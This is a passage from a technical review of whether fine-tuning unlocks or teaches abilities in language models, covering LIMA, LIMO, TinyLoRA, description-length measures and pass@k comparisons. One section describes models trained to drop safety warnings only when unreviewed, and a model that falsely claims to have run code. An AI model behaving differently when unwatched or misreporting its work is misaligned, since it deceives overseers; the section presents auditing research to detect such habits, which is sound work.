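Their other evidence comes from comparing a chat model with its base model token by token. They had the chat model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in it. For Llama-2-7B, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens it ranked lowest were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

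This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because at every position the base model continues from text that the chat model has written. On a task with many dependent steps, a few different tokens can decide the outcome, so a base model could agree with the chat model at most positions and still fail the task. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) applies the token comparison to reasoning models and concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier work on chat suggested.

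### What preference judges reward

A further problem with the chat studies is that the judge can favor wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o choose between the two copies' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24%. Since the LIMA copy was right on only 14.7%, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer from it on at least 69.7% of the problems.

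The judge's preferences matched accuracy better on questions that require combining two facts. The copy trained on such questions was more accurate (36% against 21%) and also won more comparisons (57% against 20%). Preference and accuracy can therefore agree, but not reliably.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found another sign that the form of answers matters a lot. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets, without careful curation. Models trained on these beat models trained on LIMA's examples when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 judged the answers. Longer answers may contain more useful content, so the finding does not prove that the judges were wrong.

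A chat study of this kind therefore gives good evidence that a base model can quickly learn to present what it knows, but little evidence about abilities the model lacks. Few of the prompts require such abilities, and when one does, the judge may overlook the model's failure.

### Reasoning with a few hundred examples

Later studies used problems with a right answer. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed worked solutions. The model scored 57.1% on the AIME competition problems and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with 1,000 questions and reasoning traces.

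At test time, Muennighoff and colleagues appended the word "Wait" when their model was about to end its reasoning, and the model often corrected its mistakes. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or about two more of the 30 problems. The word "Wait" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must have come from the model.

Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. The small dataset therefore came after a great deal of earlier training, and the 6.5% in the comparison was another fine-tuned model's score, not the starting model's.

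In Ye and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, a few examples suffice if pre-training has "comprehensively encoded" the knowledge of the field. This is more careful than the original, but it is hard to test. If a few hundred examples fail to produce an ability, a defender can say that the knowledge was incomplete. To avoid that, researchers would need to measure the knowledge separately, before fine-tuning.

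*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a measurement by splitting the AIME 2024 questions by difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than half of the easy questions. It averaged about 10% on the medium ones, failing every attempt on half of them, but training on about 1,000 long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the average to around 90%. Models with this little training reached only about 25% on the hard questions. With more examples, accuracy on those questions grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off near 65%. None of the models in the study could solve the hardest questions.

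A thousand examples seem far from enough for the hard questions, even though these come from the same competition as the medium ones and need much the same school mathematics. Testing only the medium questions would have suggested that a thousand examples were almost enough for everything.

The size of the jump on the medium questions calls for some caution, because Sun and colleagues sorted the questions partly by how models with small-scale fine-tuning had done on them. "Medium" roughly means that the starting model usually failed and the lightly tuned ones usually succeeded, so a large jump is built into the category. The scores of zero are also uncertain, because eight failures in eight attempts at a question are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 31%.

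Another of their experiments is better evidence for unlocking. They trained separate copies of the model on problems from a single field, such as algebra, number theory or geometry. The field made hardly any difference, provided there were at least 500 long enough solutions in R1's style. If the examples had mainly taught mathematics, a copy trained on algebra should have lagged on geometry. The copies shared a habit of working at length and checking their own steps.

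### Thirteen parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary fine-tuning changes billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes far fewer. It freezes each weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across a whole model of 8 billion parameters, that still comes to about 3 million.

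Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the few numbers in v, which many layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers, 26 bytes in total, with GRPO on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

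The rules of arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so whatever produced the extra correct answers must have been in the model beforehand. This makes it a very clear case of unlocking. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

But the model already solved three quarters of the problems before training, and possibly more. In another experiment in the same paper, with a different test set-up, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the headline gain may therefore depend on how the researchers prompted the model and graded its answers. The model was also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment did not start from a base model.

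Harder problems seem to need larger updates. Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training 392 parameters gave 83% of the gain from full fine-tuning on GSM8K, where the model started at 65.5%, but only half of the gain on AIME 2024, where it started at 13.3%. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the score fell again with 6,272 parameters, so this is at most a hint that small updates work best on tasks the model already does well.

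Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and that all their results concern mathematics.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for four models trained with reinforcement learning. It trained a small LoRA adapter on each starting model to imitate the trained one, using 100 random problems. The adapters matched the trained models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. But they contained 0.27–0.49% of the parameters, which is 19 to 34 million for a 7-billion-parameter model, so this is much weaker evidence than the result with 13 parameters. The tasks were again two benchmarks on which current models start with high scores.

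### Accuracy that keeps rising

Raghavendra and colleagues made the most direct attack on the hypothesis. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 or more for some tasks, and scored them on mathematics, code, instruction following and multi-step questions. In every case accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

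P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the task and the model. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but within the range of the experiments there was no sign of the early plateau in the LIMA paper.

They also used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3 8B's wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is strong evidence against the claim about format. They also argue that total errors follow reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, but this argument is weaker because the r² values for mathematics are close (0.98 and 0.93) and are based on only four versions of the model.

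For the remaining experiment, on knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pre-training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step one, such as who that artist's father is. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on the direct questions and their answers. One copy had already been trained on multi-step questions that contained no new facts.

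| Correct answers out of 100 | Direct, before and after | Two-step, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 → 65 | 12 → 37 |
| Copy with practice in multi-step questions | 32 → 81 | 27 → 55 |

The direct questions mostly test whether the model remembers its training examples. The two-step questions also require the model to combine a new fact with something it learned in pre-training, and both versions got much better at this. Post-training can evidently teach a model facts in a form it can use.

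The same table also shows some unlocking. Practice alone raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32, although the practice material didn't mention the events, so the model must have already known or been able to guess some of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pre-training, and a model learning a hundred news items afterwards does not contradict that as a description of the usual case. The experiment does refute the stronger reading that Raghavendra and colleagues set out to test, that all knowledge comes from pre-training.

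Lambert's elicitation theory keeps the claim that a model's abilities come mostly from pre-training but drops the claim that post-training mainly teaches format. In an essay for Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he cites OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average test score his team raised from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pre-training alone. He objects to the word "superficial" because, he writes, a few thousand examples can improve scores on chat leaderboards without improving harder abilities, and reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise scores on a range of reasoning tests.

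His strongest argument for elicitation is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat training on millions of worked examples. But the model writes several answers to every problem, so the difference in the amount of training data is smaller than it sounds. In the GSM8K runs by Morris and colleagues, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 graded answers.

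### What the number of examples can prove

Zhou and colleagues themselves inferred that a small number of examples should suffice, so it was fair for their critics to test this. But the inference is shaky, because a model may have an ability and still need a lot of training to use it reliably.

Sun and colleagues broke one of the hard AIME questions, a geometry problem, into four parts. The LIMO model solved each of the first three parts in at least seven of eight attempts and the last in two of eight. Multiplying the four rates gives 19%, not far from its one success in eight attempts at the whole problem. The model could solve every part, but it failed the whole problem because it could not reliably solve them all in a row. Sun and colleagues also report that models with small-scale fine-tuning can solve as many AIME questions as DeepSeek-R1 if they get several attempts, though their average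 accuracy is much lower. Slow improvement on such questions looks largely like growing reliability.

The number of examples also depends on the training method. Training 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct brought it to only 83% on GSM8K with supervised fine-tuning, against 91% with reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the training signal. A worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, with nothing to mark which ones matter, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and that bit is relevant. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning brought many new attention heads into use and GRPO only a few. A power law measured with supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect the training method as much as the model.

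So the number of examples a model needs is not enough to establish whether the ability was already there. In the news experiment, for example, one question and answer per event taught the model most of the facts, even though those facts were certainly not in its pre-training data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and Lambert differently. They argue that the hypothesis has to specify a level of performance, since a model may need little information to do a task fairly well and a great deal to do it nearly perfectly, and they propose a measure of that information. Specifying a level removes the contradiction between the early plateau in chat and the power laws on other tasks. It also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a small change is enough to reach some level of performance on many tasks. They decline to say how small a change, or how high a score, would count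 as superficial.

Most of these studies don't measure the base model's success rate on each problem. A base model that scores 30% on a mathematics benchmark may have a 30% chance of solving each problem, like Anna, the careless pupil. Or it may have a 60% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, which is closer to Ben, who had never learned long division. If it gave 16 answers to each problem, it would get at least one right on 99.7% of the problems in the first case and 50% in the second. If fine-tuning on thousands of examples then doubles its accuracy, the model has become more reliable in the first case and may have gained a new ability in the second.

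Lambert accepts in his essay that post-training can teach new skills, and says that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. He considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to the skill in pre-training. That is probably a sensible default for a developer deciding where to spend money, but it assumes an answer to the question of where abilities come from. The news experiment shows that researchers can sometimes avoid this assumption by choosing material that the base model cannot have seen.

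## Measuring in bits how much a model learns from fine-tuning

Counting examples or changed parameters gives only a rough idea of how much fine-tuning adds to a model. Many examples may repeat what the model could already predict, and a parameter stored in 16 bits may add much less than 16 bits of information. Two research groups have tried to measure the amount directly, in bits.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

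Vergara-Browne and colleagues build on Kolmogorov complexity, which defines the information in a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A billion digits of π contain far less information than a billion random digits, because a short program can compute the digits of π, while a program that prints random digits can do little better than list them.

To extend the idea to tasks, they describe a task T by the probability of each possible input and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is

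C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model's weights θ, which don't count toward the length. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task.

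A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can use the model to reach a score of δ on that task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that pre-trained models are adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many useful tasks that would need a very long program without them.

No procedure can compute these complexities in general, but any working program gives an upper bound, which is enough to estimate the conditional complexity. The information a model contains still cannot be estimated, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program for school mathematics without a pre-trained model.

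Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote three kinds of Python programs. Some store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering questions. Others store the weights of a trained LoRA adapter. The rest store a prompt with a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task as in URIAL, and do not change the model's weights.

The programs use the language model itself to compress the examples and prompts they store. If the model gives a text probability p, the text takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a passage that the model predicts well needs almost no space. Fine-tuning on stored examples can therefore be a compact way to describe a change to a model. Storing the change to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, takes 3 billion bits at one bit per parameter, while the largest training dataset in the study takes up about 30 million bits.

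### What a few thousand bits can do

The main experiments used SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, all taken from the end of the first stage of pre-training. Without adaptation, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43.

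Even these figures overstate how much was added, because they include the Python script. Running the unadapted model already takes a script of 2,952 bits, and the program that reached 72.2% is only 1,406 bits longer, or about 176 characters of text. As with the 13 parameters of Morris and colleagues, such a small addition must mostly unlock abilities the model already had. The evidence is cleaner here because these models had not been through instruction tuning.

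Complexities this small depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of a million bits but could exceed the entire length of a 4,000-bit program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't count any Python libraries toward a program's length, and they point out that someone could cheat by moving a program's contents into a library.

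Higher scores require many more bits. The 32-billion model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the entire program that scored 72.2%, and even longer programs barely raised the score. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable rules such as "use only lowercase", the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

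### The same curves before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same model at three stages, with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training. With random weights, the best program for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of 5 million bits. The pre-trained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's score.

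They conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training reduces the number of bits needed to reach it. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful for two reasons.

The reported 50 billion bits is about enough to store all of SmolLM3's parameters at 16 bits each, so this "program" is in effect a new copy of the model. A program could instead store the compressed training data, about 30 million bits, and repeat the same training run to get the same weights. The reported figure is thus only an upper bound, and the true complexity must be more than a thousand times lower.

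The other reason is that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. This put some of the information needed for those tests into the weights, so the program could be shorter. As a check, they also plotted curves for translation and for e-SNLI, a dataset about logical inference, but drew no separate conclusion from them.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the paper's programs got the pre-trained model above 58.4%, even by fine-tuning all of its weights. This could be a sign that post-training instilled new ability. But if the pre-trained checkpoint was again the one from the end of the first stage, the difference also includes the effect of 3.2 trillion tokens of later pre-training.

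### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second measure. It uses the same kind of compression, but to measure how much of the training data a model turns into better predictions.

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob has the original model and all the training questions, but not the answers, which the paper calls labels. Alice compresses the first label with the original model and sends it. Both then train on that example in exactly the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to compress the next label. As the model improves, the labels take fewer bits. The total for n labels is the sequential coding cost,

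MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ after training on the i − 1 examples before it. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of this cost is for details that don't help with new questions. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what n new labels would cost with the final model. The rest is the excess description length,

EDL = MDL − n · L,

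where L is the final model's average cost per label on test questions. Training may go through the data many times before L is measured, but only the first pass counts towards MDL.

### A worked example

If each question has four possible answers, a model that guesses gives the correct one a probability of 1/4, so encoding the label takes 2 bits. After training on eight questions, a successful model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.93, and encoding the label takes about 0.1 bits. The table shows four invented cases.

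| Case | Cost of each label in turn, in bits | MDL | 8 · L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | 2, 0.5, then 0.1 six times | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Missing ability | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.3, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Ability already in use | 0.1 eight times | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Random labels | 2 eight times | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The model with a latent ability and the model without it perform equally well before fine-tuning and equally well after it, but the first only has to learn what kind of answer the questions require, while the second has to learn how to answer them.

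If the labels are random, no label helps to predict the next one, so encoding each takes 2 bits however long the training lasts. The model may memorise all eight, but the labels of new questions still take 2 bits each, so the two totals cancel. An EDL near zero can mean either that the model had nothing left to learn or that the data contained nothing that helps to predict new labels. The final test loss distinguishes the two cases. EDL can be negative if memorising makes predictions on new questions worse.

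EDL also depends on the training procedure, and a badly tuned one can make unlocking look like instilling. For example, if the researchers fine-tune the model with the latent ability at too low a learning rate, it will take longer to settle on the right answers, and its numbers may look just like those in the second row. EDL values are therefore comparable only if the training procedure is the same.

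One example can sometimes be enough. Suppose a model could read a task in eight equally likely ways, and the first example has a label that fits only one of them. Encoding that label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and it shows which reading to use for every later question. The mutual information between two variables never exceeds the entropy of either, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that a label can share more information with the underlying rule than the label's own entropy. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, though that bit may improve many later answers.

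### How EDL changes with more examples

A single value of EDL doesn't say where unlocking ends and instilling begins. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In one of their simplified models, a missing ability consists of K separate concepts, and the model learns each concept from the first example that contains it. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits on each question about it, EDL per example after n examples is about

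(KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 2 bits, this comes to 0.09 bits per example for a training set of 10, 0.60 for 179 and 0.20 for 1,000. At first the model fails on most test questions because they concern concepts that weren't in its training examples. As the training set covers more concepts, each example becomes more useful. The number of bits per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, after which most examples repeat something the model has already learned.

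If there is only one thing to learn, the first example adds 2 bits to the EDL and the rest add none. EDL per example is then 2/n, which falls from the start. So a curve that only falls suggests unlocking, and a curve that rises before it falls suggests instilling.

In this simplified model, however, the two patterns are opposite ends of one scale, and a researcher can miss the rise. A researcher whose smallest training set had 300 examples would see only the fall, and could conclude that the model had a latent ability when it had actually learned 100 new concepts.

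Learning a format can hide the rise too. Suppose every answer has to begin with a fixed phrase that takes 12 bits to encode the first time, 4 bits the second time and none after that. Those 16 bits are almost twice the EDL of the missing ability in the table. They add 2 bits per example over eight examples, but only 0.02 over 800. Per-example EDL therefore starts high and then drops, even if the ability has hardly begun to develop. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

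### The companion experiments

A companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports experiments applying EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Unlocking an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large part of the model's best performance.

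Donoway and colleagues found that EDL per token fell steadily with more data in cases of unlocking and rose at first in cases of teaching. This held across Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Shuffling the labels brought EDL per token close to zero, as the theory predicts.

In the most persuasive experiment, the model first learned a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the unlocking pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Without such an experiment, a sceptic could say that the tasks labelled as teaching were simply harder.

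In the companion work, Donoway and colleagues also examined when LoRA does worse than fine-tuning the whole model. It did worse above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for unlocking, and above 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, those thresholds are roughly 30,000 to 300,000 bits for unlocking and 3 million for teaching. A storage limit would be the same in both cases, so something else must be involved. They do not identify the cause.

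An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. These percentages depend on how much full fine-tuning achieved. If full fine-tuning taught the model nothing new, a small update could close the whole gap on a task the model still mostly fails.

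### Hidden behaviours

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues apply a similar idea to propensities. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to behave badly (for instance, by leaving out obvious safety warnings) only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control models had no such habit. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt brought out the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups.

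The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, changing a random 5% of its parameters. The models with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster than their controls. Neither group learned anything when too few parameters were changed, and the controls caught up when too many were.

The method also worked on habits that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Training 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search of prompts had failed to trigger. Safety tuning probably works against both, though, so slow learning could be due to that tuning as well as to the absence of a habit.

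A test on Google's Gemma3-27b-it shows that the amount of training needed doesn't measure ability alone. Training 5% of the adapter was enough to make the model express distress, which it was already known to do. Making it answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%, even though it can presumably write Greek on request.

Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven models in AuditBench, a public collection, from the original Qwen3-14B. They chose these seven partly because the hidden behaviour was clearly visible before any fine-tuning, so the method may do less well on models whose hidden behaviour is harder to see. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

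### What a low first-try score can hide

In the worked example, the models with and without the ability both start at 25%. Researchers who sort tasks by pass@1 would put both cases in the same band. More attempts would not separate them either, since a model that guesses among four answers has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries.

A first-try score can greatly understate what a model is able to do. On GSM8K with a bare prompt, the unadapted 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model seems unable to solve most of the problems, yet 1,406 extra bits bring it to 72.2%. Dropping tasks with low first-try scores would exclude this case of unlocking along with any cases of instilling, but researchers who keep those tasks can't treat a rise from a low score as proof of a new ability. Reweighting by base success rate can't separate unlocking from instilling, because both can start at the same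 rate.

Sorting tasks by bits instead would require training data for every task, and each measurement would still describe a whole set of questions rather than a single problem. A mixed set can hide a new skill because, as Donoway and colleagues show, a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the questions improves the average by only πΔ. If 2% of a benchmark's questions require a skill the model lacks, and learning it saves 3 bits on each, the average improvement is 0.06 bits per question. On a benchmark that consists mostly of tasks the base model can nearly do, evidence of unlocking can easily obscure this improvement.

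A small number of bits doesn't prove that an ability was latent, and neither does a small number of examples. Suppose the base model in the news experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues gives each correct answer a probability of one in a thousand. Encoding the 100 labels then takes about 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total, fewer than the 1,406 bits that unlocked school mathematics. If the test questions cover other events, EDL will be close to zero, as it is with random labels, because knowing one news item rarely helps to predict another.

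EDL also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so Alice has no given labels to send, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to this case needs further work. A program as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it could store an adapter trained with reinforcement learning, but they used only supervised training. Their bounds may well come down with reinforcement learning, since Morris and colleagues improved performance more by training 13 parameters that way than by supervised fine-tuning.

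## Before-and-after comparisons on mathematics and coding benchmarks

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from a simpler comparison. Researchers take a public model and a version of it trained with RLVR, have both answer the same problems many times, and plot pass@k against k. The original model should catch up given enough tries if training only unlocked existing abilities, but not if it instilled new ones.

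### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR gives a model new ways of reasoning or only helps it find its existing ones faster. For mathematics, they used the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models and Llama 3.1 8B. An open project, SimpleRLZoo, had trained versions of these models with GRPO on two sets of school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

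The study sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the six mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME 2024. The base and trained models got the same prompt. It contained no worked examples, because those might have helped the base model reason.

With one try per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the stronger trained models also lost their initial lead of up to 30 points. The same reversal occurred for two coding models and for a vision model trained on geometry problems.

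Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a list of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

A third test used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues collected 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the same range as those of the base model's most typical answers.

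Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR improves "sampling efficiency" but narrows the "reasoning boundary", and that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed above its base model at every k. They suspect that RLVR explores too little, because the space of possible answers is enormous and a pre-trained model rarely produces answers far from what it already tends to write. They expect more from better exploration and from training in which a model acts over several turns.

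The researchers also looked for simpler causes, such as the trained model's less varied answers. They raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large k. Using 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly.

### How far the curves support the conclusion

The perplexity test is the weakest part of the argument. It covers two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. In a 1,000-token answer, replacing a token that has a probability of nearly 1 with one that has a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the whole answer about a million times less likely.

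The pass@k results are stronger, but they depend on the benchmark and the length of training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
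| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model left only 19 MATH500 problems unsolved in 256 tries, so training had little room to raise pass@256. The score did rise at first, by five problems. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries, and three also did so on the Omni-MATH test problems. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently do better at large k.

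The fall on Omni-MATH is harder to dismiss. It amounts to about 43 problems, and the base model had left some 250 unsolved, so there was plenty of room for a gain. Wu and colleagues also found evidence against blaming the ceiling alone when they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 rose from 78.2% to 81.8% with fine-tuning and fell to 72.9% with DAPO. Both copies had the same room to improve, so the difference must come from the training.

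The curves support the claim that ordinary RLVR tends to make a model lose some of its rarer successes, and that it loses more as training goes on. They don't establish the wider claim that a model's reasoning stays within the limits of its base model. With eight answers per problem, GRPO seldom gets any signal from a problem that the base model fails 256 times in a row, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of training on problems the model could already solve.

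### ProRL and the puzzles

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the most direct reply. They suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on more varied tasks, including puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems and check answers. They penalised drift from a reference model, which they reset periodically so that the trained model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model always solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however often they sampled it.

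Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more tries and found that the starting model's scores of zero were unreliable, because it often gave its answer in a form that the checking program didn't accept. For example, it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome or wrote repeated prime factors as powers. ProRL had learned the expected forms by training on Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and made the marking more lenient.

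They plot 15 puzzle tasks under these rules. On nine of them, both models reached 100% with enough tries. For example, ProRL solved 96% of the hard graph-colouring puzzles on the first try and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 tries. On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of tries. On the other three, the starting model overtook it. In one of these, which involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first try and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 tries ProRL had reached 30% and the starting model 40%.

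On most of the puzzles, then, training seems to have unlocked an ability the model already had, and some of the original zero scores may have come from wrongly formatted answers. The three tasks on which ProRL kept its lead are the most likely to show a new ability. Wu and colleagues suggest that even on these tasks, the model may have learned to combine steps it could already do separately.

On the standard benchmarks, the result depends a good deal on what the starting model could already do. The table shows the share of questions each model solved at least once in 8,192 tries on the four mathematics sets and in 2,048 tries on the others.

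| Test | Starting model | ProRL | Gained, of those unsolved before | Lost, of those solved before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 498 |
| AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 2 | 3 of 28 |
| OlympiadBench | 92.7% | 89.3% | 3 of 49 | 26 of 626 |
| Minerva | 71.7% | 63.6% | 0 of 77 | 22 of 195 |
| SciBench (science) | 94.1% | 90.5% | 10 of 41 | 35 of 651 |
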